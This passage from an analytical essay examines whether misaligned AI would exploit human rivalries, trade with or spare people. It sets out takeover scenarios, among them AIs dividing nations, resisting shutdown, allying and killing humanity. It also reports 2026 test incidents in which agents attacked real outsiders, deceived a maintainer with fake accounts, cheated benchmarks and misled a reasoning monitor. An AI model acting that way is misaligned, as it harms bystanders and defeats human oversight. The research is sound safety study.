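or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *sm* equals *n*. Division makes each part weaker, but it also means the movement can survive more defeats. The table applies the formula to people facing a single AI (*n* = 1).

| Strength of the AI relative to all people | People's chance if united | People's chance as two groups | What the AI gains from the division |
|---|---|---|---|
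| 0.2 | 83.3% | 89.7% | −6.4 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 42.9% | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 33.3% | 23.8% | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

People do better as two groups against a weak AI, because the AI has to get two battles ahead to beat them. But Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best if the opponent is strong enough.

In this model, the AI gains most from human division when it is roughly twice as strong as people, since it could still lose to them. An AI a hundred times as strong would win 99% of the time even against a united world, so it would have little reason to keep people apart.

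Park and Tegmark then let the movement's members vote on merging into fewer parts, which requires everyone's agreement. Each member pays a cost *c* at once and, if the movement wins, receives a benefit *b* in every later period. A member with discount rate *r* gains from merging if

[*b* / (eʳ − 1)] × (increase in *q*) > *c*

The term in square brackets is the present value of all the later benefits. For two countries facing an AI twice as strong as both together, merging adds 9.5 percentage points to the chance of winning, so each country should agree only if victory is worth more than 10.5 times the cost. The annual benefit has to be just over half the cost at a discount rate of 5% a year, and almost seven times the cost at 50%.

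A member might refuse to join a united response because it cares little about the future, underestimates the harm or expects to benefit if the other side wins. It might also think that the opponent is too weak to require a united response, or too strong for one to work. A country that believed the AI was a hundred times as strong as people would join only if it valued victory at about 200 times what it would lose by joining.

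A strong opponent can gain by encouraging any of these beliefs. It might promise one country a share of the spoils and persuade another that resistance is hopeless. One of Park and Tegmark's examples is Keep America Beautiful, which packaging companies and their associates set up. Its advertisements treated waste as a problem of individual littering. According to Park and Tegmark, this divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. They also list remarks by AI company leaders that could encourage each belief, but acknowledge that the remarks don't prove an intention to divide anyone.

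The model leaves out much of what makes countries rivals. Its groups never fight one another, and none of them gains from another's defeat. The United States and China would each see losing a lead over the other as a reason not to unite, and that reason could be very strong. The model also keeps people's total strength the same however they divide it, whereas an arms race might make both countries stronger or exhaust them. Finally, it assumes that people know they have an opponent, but an AI that nobody had recognised as a threat would have less need to divide them.

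### Two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described in two scenarios how a misaligned AI might benefit from a race between countries. The invented events show what the group finds plausible and how one event might lead to another, but they aren't evidence that any of it will happen.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI whose goals give people almost no weight. Safety researchers find signs that it is misaligned and want to stop using it. But OpenBrain's Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the committee that oversees the company votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows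 down.

Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it makes itself useful instead. It persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special zones where AI directs the building of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The American and Chinese AIs don't want to fight each other, so they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. The new AI secretly serves their goals rather than either country's. In 2030 it finds people too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them.

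The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions. Three American companies are within a month of one another, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. After both countries stop using Agent-4, it offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. The United States threatens to punish countries that use it and offers the others a share of American computing power.

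By late 2027 the two misaligned AIs estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. They encourage hostility towards the United States, and Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the Emirates. The United States retaliates but doesn't escalate. The AIs decide a wider war is unlikely and bargain with Elara-3, an American AI that is on people's side. They agree to leave the Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe.

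Human rivalry greatly affects the AIs' plans in both stories, though the misaligned AIs don't care which country wins. In *AI 2027*, it gets them more freedom and more factories. In the 2026 scenario, it gives Agent-4 somewhere to flee after the two leading countries have rejected it. One government's restraint there ruins the AIs' best chance of a takeover. China's leaders trust their AI in the same scenario and eventually lose power.

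Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought the 2026 scenario was a little too fast and too optimistic. He suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a world war. According to a note to the scenario, the deal between the AIs could also have collapsed, but the version in which it holds was easier to model.

The real drone strikes of March 2026 make an attack on an Emirati data centre plausible, but they are not evidence that an AI could provoke one. Both stories rely on AIs that are very good at politics. *AI 2027* argues that its plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. That much skill may be enough to get factories approved during an arms race, but it is harder to believe it would be enough to hide a takeover from two governments for years.

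### Alliances and conflict among AIs

AIs with different goals cooperate against people in both scenarios. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, gives a general reason to expect this. Powerful AIs could negotiate with one another much faster and in more detail than they could with people. They might be able to inspect one another's code, or predict one another's decisions because they reason in similar ways. They could then build a successor that serves a mixture of their goals. People couldn't safely join such a deal because they couldn't check that the successor would give them their share.

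The essay compares people to the leader of a small tribe who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers are old enemies, but they talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, and each can offer the other more than the tribe can.

One reader replied that colonial powers usually fought each other for territory. The reader thought that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, and that the choice of colonial ally probably mattered. The essay's author asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off. Another reader doubted that AIs would get a chance to conspire, because software services often handle one request and then forget it. An AI might assess a patient's treatment and, a moment later, the stability of a building, with no memory of the patient. This would protect people only if companies built their AIs that way, and an AI running a long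 project needs to remember what it has done.

Misaligned AIs would also have reasons to fight, since each would want resources that the others would use for something else. The AI Futures Project points out that each AI would do best to cooperate while that was useful and then seize power alone. In the 2026 scenario, the alliance between Agent-4 and the Chinese AI holds because neither can win by itself. Such an alliance would be most at risk when one member was about to become strong enough to win alone.

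People could have something to offer whether the AIs fought or cooperated. Suppose anyone with more than half of the world's AI chips can defeat everyone else. One AI controls 48% of the chips, another 45%, and a small country the remaining 7%. If the AIs are enemies, either can win with the country's help, so the country has as much bargaining power as they do. If the AIs join forces, they have 93% and don't need the country. But if they had only 45% between them and several countries shared the rest, even an alliance of AIs would need human partners.

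The country's advantage might not last. Once one of the AIs had made enough chips of its own, it would no longer need the country's 7%, and the country might have no way to make that AI keep its promises.

### When the dependence might end

An AI might stop needing human experts long before it stopped needing human manual labor. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanotechnology takes over. According to the paper, the first stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

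Lee can imagine an AI running a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He thinks the AI would still need tens of millions of people, because so many small tasks are spread around the world. If it needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if the AI also had millions of robots.

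The number of people an AI needs affects how much human rivalries matter to it. An AI that needs tens of millions depends on whole economies, so a trade war or an invasion could ruin it. If it needs only a few thousand, it might survive with the support of one government or company, and a rivalry might help it find a willing one. Cotra notes that a small group of people whom the AI had coerced or won over could then make a takeover possible. An AI might even take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, since it would need to be self-sufficient only to survive without them.

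Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen. They disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains, which progress in AI could provide. Lee thinks they also have clumsy hands and break down too often. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything.

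The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The current supply of precision gears for their joints would be enough for about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière think that if robots became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly make 5 to 10 million.

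At 3 million a year, it would take ten years to build 30 million robots. If each robot lasted only two years, there would never be more than 6 million working at once, so Lee's worry about breakdowns matters a great deal. But Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, production would grow from 3 million robots a year to 96 million in five years. Lee mainly doubts that full automation will come soon enough for such growth to start.

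A race between countries could speed up robot production and so shorten the time during which an AI needs people. Denain and Rivière found that American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the rivalry behind such a race could also lead to a war that destroys the AI's hardware.

Even an AI that didn't depend on people would have to plan around states that could attack it or build a competing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to plan for both threats.

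## Whether an indifferent AI would trade with people or leave them alone

An AI that did not need people, and did not care about them at all, might still gain by trading with them, or might find that removing them was not worth the effort.

### Trade when one side is better at everything

According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either design 100 machine parts or repair 10 machines, while a person can design one part or repair one machine. In the time it takes to repair one machine, the AI could design ten parts, but the person could design only one. If the AI gives the person four designs for each repair, the person ends the hour with four designs instead of one, and the AI has six more than if it had done the repair itself.

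This calculation assumes that the person will be there to trade with. Suppose the AI could instead take the land and energy that keep the person alive and use them to produce two extra designs an hour. It would still do better to trade, since trade saves it six. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | AI's gain from trade (designs per hour) | AI's gain from its best alternative | What the AI does |
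|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | Trades |
| The person's land and energy would yield 8 designs | 6 | 8 | Takes them |
| Explaining and checking the work costs 5 designs | 1 | 2 | Takes the land and energy |
| Threats would get the repair done for 2 designs instead of 4 | 6 | 8 | Forces the person to work |
| A new robot lets the AI do a repair at the cost of half a design | 0.3 | 2 | Takes the land and energy |

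In the last row, the robot makes the AI so good at repairs that the person would do better designing parts and buying repairs from the AI. At a price of three quarters of a design per repair, the AI gains a third of a design from the person's hour of work. Comparative advantage still exists, but the AI's gain is too small to make up for the land and energy.

Yudkowsky accepts the principle in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) and works through an example in which trade saves one country an hour of labour and another five hours. He objects that the principle assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but it didn't always pay to feed them. European settlers traded with Native Americans, for example in furs, but also took their land, which was often worth more to the settlers than the trade.

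Some economists are more hopeful about human work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reports the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people to make more AI might be profitable there. Other economists expect wages to fall to the cost of the computing that could replace human work. If a penny's worth of computing could do an hour of somebody's job, the job would pay about a penny an hour, even if the worker needed more than that for food.

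### Ants, horses and better workers

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace thinks this is because we can't communicate with ants, even though they could do useful work for us. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or look for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5. We can't force them to do this work, and we can't tell a colony what we want or promise it a plate of honey in the garden if it leaves the kitchen. People and AIs can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

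Grace's argument shows that a large difference in power doesn't rule out trade. But ants would be useful because they can do things that people can't, and she accepts that an AI may eventually be able to do everything people do. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. People keep cows, he says, partly because they can't yet turn the same materials into anything more useful. Horses that are no longer economically useful survive because some people like horses.

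Grace's point is strongest while an AI still depends on people, and Soares's once robots can do human jobs more cheaply.

### What people could withhold

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a superintelligence might have selfish reasons for restraint. Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare zero weight and wants zinc, which people own. The AI would most like to steal the zinc and go unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than be punished for stealing it, so it buys if it expects people to punish theft. People have a reason to punish theft only if doing so leaves them better off than letting the AI keep what it stole.

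Thompson then considers cases where people have less and less power. If they can't punish an AI but can move to a rival's territory, each AI has to limit what it takes or lose the people who produce it. If a single AI rules everywhere, a patient one still leaves people something so that they produce more next year. Suppose people would produce 100 units if the AI took nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point it took. Taking 90% would bring it 9 units, while taking 50% would bring it 25.

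In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has no long-term interest in people, but it still can't steal what they haven't made yet. If they threaten to produce only enough to live on, the AI may have to pay them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can't punish, can't escape and can't give a reason to care about the future.

These protections rely on the AI's self-interest and require no concern for people. Except for punishment, they work only if the AI wants something that living people produce. Zinc ore is already in the ground, and an AI with its own mining robots could take it even if nobody ever worked again.

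Mohseni adds that a deal can be better for people than no deal and still leave them worse off than they were before AI. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI technology makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of the stock to be as well off as before. Giving up that fifth would leave the AI with 80% of the stock, so an AI that didn't care about people would do better to keep everything if it could produce more than 80% as much without their help as with it.

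People might still get their fifth by threatening to do damage. Against a fully independent AI, the threatened damage would have to exceed a fifth of everything the AI could produce, an amount that grows as the AI becomes more capable. People without such a threat might have to accept much less. If they would lose half of what they had before AI in a conflict, they would be better off with a deal that left them 60% of it.

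### Why the two sides might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war between states to AIs and people. Suppose side A would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources in dispute. A can then expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

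*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

With even odds and a war that destroys 20% of the resources, each side can expect 40% from fighting. Any division that gives both at least 40% is better for both.

Neither side has to care about the other for this to work, and it gives even a completely indifferent AI a reason to pay attention to human rivalries. If a quarrel between countries reduced people's chance of winning a conflict with the AI from 50% to 30%, the AI could refuse any share below 56%, whereas before it would have accepted 40%.

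Goldstein thinks that several of the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between AIs and people. One is disagreement about who would win. AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides would have a reason to bluff. If each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would insist on at least 56% of what was in dispute, and no division could satisfy both.

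Another is that AIs are getting more powerful. Suppose the two sides are dividing a yearly supply of resources for ten years. Each would have an even chance of winning a war now, but from the second year the AI's chance would be 90%. It would then refuse any share below 72%, leaving people at most 28%. Even if it gave them the whole of the first year's supply, they would get at most 3.52 years' worth in total. Fighting at once would get them 4 on average, so they would fight. The AI could avoid the war if it could bind itself to more generous terms later, but people would have no way to hold it to them. Expecting people to attack, the AI might attack first.

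Goldstein argues that an off switch would be especially hard to negotiate for the same reason. An AI that accepted one would be in a weaker position in every later negotiation, including any about removing the switch.

Once a war started, it might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes stop at a coastline or refrain from using nuclear weapons because both sides recognise the same boundary. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so people might have none to spare in return for AIs sparing human ones. The AIs' data centres may also be in human cities. Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast those abilities grow and perhaps giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

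He restricts his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. The model doesn't apply to conflicts as one-sided as people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing. An AI that much stronger than people would need a different reason to keep the peace.

### Legal rights and early deals

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes conflict between people and AI more likely. AI systems are property, and a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI would have a reason to resist, which would give people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other side does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

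They reject some obvious solutions. Threatening to punish an AI achieves little if it already expects people to switch it off. An AI would find it hard to trust a legal right not to be switched off, because people might withdraw that right as AIs became more capable. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

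Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more would give both sides a reason to stay at peace.

Whether that is enough depends on what the AI would gain by attacking. Suppose trade is worth 1 unit a year to it and destroying people would bring it 8 units once. If it values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, all future trade is worth 10 units, so it keeps trading. At 80%, the trade is worth only 5 units, so it attacks. But if an attack would instead give it land worth 2 units every year, it would attack however patient it was, because the land would always be worth twice as much as the trade.

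Salib and Goldstein think people could keep a comparative advantage in some work for longer than many expect, but they don't present legal rights as a complete solution. As Mohseni notes, they set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

Property rights could also help an AI prepare to turn against people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers this objection to a proposal for AI-run corporations. It replies that courts could confiscate the assets of corporations that misbehaved, that a misaligned AI would otherwise gather resources in less visible ways, and that AIs that profit from trade would have a reason to stop others from disrupting it. The first reply works only while courts are stronger than the AI.

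Other researchers want to make deals before AIs reach that point. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to cooperate, which could help people prevent later takeovers by more dangerous systems. Buck (2025), one of its writers, explains in *Linkpost* that an AI too weak to take over might have no better option than to reveal its misalignment in return for payment, while an AI that could take over probably wouldn't want the deal.

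To trade with people, the AI would have to believe that they would keep their side of the deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon over deals that rely on long-term human promises. Rivalry between companies makes such promises even less reliable. An AI that accepted an offer of computing power in ten years would need its developer to survive that long, so it would have a reason to care which company was winning.

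### Sparing a little sunlight

Some people think superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so big. Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight is a reply to them. Earth has a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres (*D*) from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that it intercepts is

π*R*² / 4π*D*² ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only the sunlight that passed through it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. People couldn't rely on trade either, because Arnault would buy a biscuit from them for $77 only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

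Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, but he chose the causes. His whole fortune would pay for only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, so he has to turn down most of the things he could spend it on. Others replied that people are asking for only one Earth and are hardly a random cause, since they created the AI. That could matter to an AI that cared about its origins, but not to a completely indifferent one.

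Yudkowsky is right that the small size of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. His conclusion also requires at least one AI to want all the sunlight it can get. He expects this because a company whose AI was content with one small solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. An AI with a goal it could fully satisfy might stop collecting sunlight much sooner, unless it built a successor without such limits.

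An indifferent AI would also want to stop people from building a second superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, since the guards would need little energy compared with the people. But even if guarding people took few resources, an AI that gained nothing from their survival would still prefer to use those resources for something else.

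### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them if doing so took few enough resources. In the comments on Soares's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that killing everybody would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from developing faster, since keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. He pointed out that humanity would happily spend more than a trillionth of its resources (a trillionth is about $100 a year) on goals such as preserving nature or respecting gods that most people doubt exist.

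Christiano thinks that training tends to produce messy preferences and that there are many ways a mind could come to care a little about its creators. He could accept putting the chance that an AI would care slightly at 50%, but not as low as 10%. Soares replies that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

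They also disagree about what an AI's slight concern for people would achieve. Soares says that people who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and would change nature a great deal by doing so. An AI that valued something roughly like humanity might replace us with an improved imitation. One of Yudkowsky's commenters imagines an AI that likes a particular kind of human brain activity and fills the world with chips that reproduce it. A more capable AI would have less need to settle for actual people, because it could more easily make something it preferred.

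*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, is more optimistic. It argues that an AI with slight concern for people would probably leave humanity alive and comfortable but with almost no share of the universe. Farmers treat animals badly to get something from them, but a superintelligence would want nothing from people that required making them suffer. The essay accepts, however, that an AI willing to use very few resources on people might let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and the internet.

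An AI that cares slightly about people might still let them die to save a tiny fraction of its resources. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses. It would give up at most 8 million stars to spare 8 billion people. If it could reach 4 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a trillionth of its resources would be 400 million stars, and it would let people die rather than give up that many. People would be much safer with an AI that set aside a fixed fraction of its resources for them than with one that weighed their lives against every star.

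Mohseni reaches a stricter conclusion about how much an AI would have to care about people. If people had no leverage and the AI always wanted more resources, keeping them as well off as they were before AI would require the weight it gave them to approach perfect alignment as its capability grew. This assumes that people and the AI want the same stock of resources. Letting people survive on a small part of a much larger stock would require less weight.

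An AI that didn't care about people at all might still spare them if it expected to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or who would be less willing to trust an AI that had destroyed its creators. This would require only self-interest from the AI, but it would also require powerful aliens who care about humanity in particular. Soares considers it possible that an AI would sell records of people's brains to aliens, though few people would regard that as being left alone.

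### How deadly a takeover might be

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. The estimate counts some outcomes short of literal death, such as an AI changing people's personalities beyond recognition without their consent. It is a rough guess about events with no precedent and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

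The largest danger in the estimate is industrial growth, which might boil the oceans or destroy the biosphere. AIs with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all this way. But Redwood Research thinks there is about a 70% chance that AIs would have at least a slight reason to spare people and that this would be enough to save them. Taking this into account, it puts the chance that industrial growth would kill everyone at about 15%. A reader who agreed with most of the reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% or 15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

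The takeover itself could also kill people. Redwood Research expects that, if industrial growth didn't cause extinction, the fighting and its aftermath would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A weaker AI might be more dangerous, because it would have more trouble winning without killing many people. Slight concern for people wouldn't stop it if killing them greatly improved its chances. Redwood Research adds a 4% chance that an AI would cause extinction because it actively wanted people dead or transformed.

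Christiano also put the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover at around 50%, but he was more worried about a war between AIs than about complete indifference as the cause. A single AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a month to keep Earth habitable. But if two AIs were racing to build factories and weapons, the one that waited might lose everything to the other.

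## How current AI systems treat outsiders when pursuing a task

No AI in use today matches the superintelligence in the argument, which needs nobody and has goals that don't involve people. But companies and testers now let AI agents work on tasks unsupervised for hours, and in 2026 several agents attacked people and organisations unconnected to their tasks. Records of these attacks and later experiments give some idea of how an AI treats strangers who could be useful to it.

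### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could hack. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off some of their safety filters to see their full abilities.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. After failing to get into the network, the agent targeted a real programmer who maintained some free software, because it had wrongly concluded that infecting the software would give it access. It submitted a malicious change to the software, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the change,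 and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent then altered the code, claimed that it had left the earlier version in by accident, and used a second account to argue in its own favour. The student began to doubt his conclusion, but he tested the code and confirmed it. The maintainer rejected the change. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but treats the attempt as serious because people increasingly leave AI agents to work unsupervised.

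The agent paid close attention to both people. It needed the maintainer's approval and the student was in the way, so it answered their objections and changed its story to suit them. An agent indifferent to them would have had the same reasons to do this, because its plan depended on what they did.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a fresh agent would take such actions, because the runs influenced one another. TechSpot reports that Mythos 5 left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents taking the test, with instructions for reusing its accounts and tools, and that later agents found and followed them.

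Anthropic also replayed the run from a point before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack.

### Facts about the victim and orders about the task

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed they were, the attack would be weak evidence of how it treats real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

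Järviniemi and colleagues tested this directly. An agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Finally, they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or stopped it and asked whether attacking would harm a real person.

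With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the limits of the exercise. With all 16, it still went on to prepare or carry out an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it went on in only 3 of 25.

An agent that gave much weight to a stranger's welfare should have attacked less often once it learned that the stranger was real. Mythos 5 talked differently after learning this but did not attack less often, whereas an explicit order not to attack changed its behaviour a great deal. This suggests that it gave more weight to the rules of its assignment than to the person it was attacking. But the order came on top of the 16 clarifications and was much harder to misread than a fact about the person's identity, so the experiment can't fully separate the weight it gave to each.

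Other models showed the same gap less strongly. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

The models rarely seem to have weighed the harm and decided it was worth it. In runs that ended in an attack, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

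### Convenient conclusions

When Mythos 5 discussed the maintainer, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared in the model's answers. In 90% of the answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers use one. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

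All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and don't think a lack of ability explains it, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments. One reason for caution is that the maintainer was real, so the researchers could more easily have overlooked a bad argument for saying so.

The cause is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish a task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its own training records, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Anthropic also found that more training aimed at good conduct reduced the bias.

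Biased reasoning can also mislead the people and programs that monitor an AI. Anthropic gave the record of a separate Mythos 5 incident to a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

### Attacks on other outsiders

That separate incident is one of four that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to it.

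| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real or off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Went on until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but attacked much less often in reruns with clues that nobody had authorised it |
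| An unreleased research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Stopped when it realised that they were real, but went on in most reruns |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

The false statement about internet access could also explain the incidents. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after testing fresh copies of Mythos 5 on the same evidence without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

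Several times, when Mythos 5 came across evidence that the internet was real, it reasoned that its planned next step would succeed either way. Whether the internet was real therefore made no difference to the task, and would matter only to an agent that cared what happened to the systems' owners or whether it had permission.

Mythos 5 also looked for resources. It tried to use credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an account. Omohundro's chess robot sought money for books and tutors for much the same reason. But Mythos 5 needed the money for its next step, and Anthropic found no sign that it was building up money or access for later use.

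These incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. But in most of those records, the model would have had little reason to attack anyone, so the search is better evidence of how often such situations arise than of what models do in them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to TechSpot, the agents were looking for the answers to a benchmark, and the incident affected four other services. They attacked other people's systems because they expected to find the answers there. SC Media notes that the agents broke out of their test environment by exploiting weaknesses in it, which AISI's agent did not do. Cheating on tests is common even when it doesn't involve outsiders.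 UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July finding of cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

An earlier case happened outside any test. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, as Anthropic recounts on its research blog. Nobody had asked this agent to hack anything, so a misunderstanding about an exercise is a less likely explanation. However, this is only one case, and an owner's instructions can strongly influence how an agent behaves.

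### A hundred simulated exercises

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 varied hacking exercises to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each exercise specified a permitted target and began with a history of failed attempts. The outside world was simulated. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it held back. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

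| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
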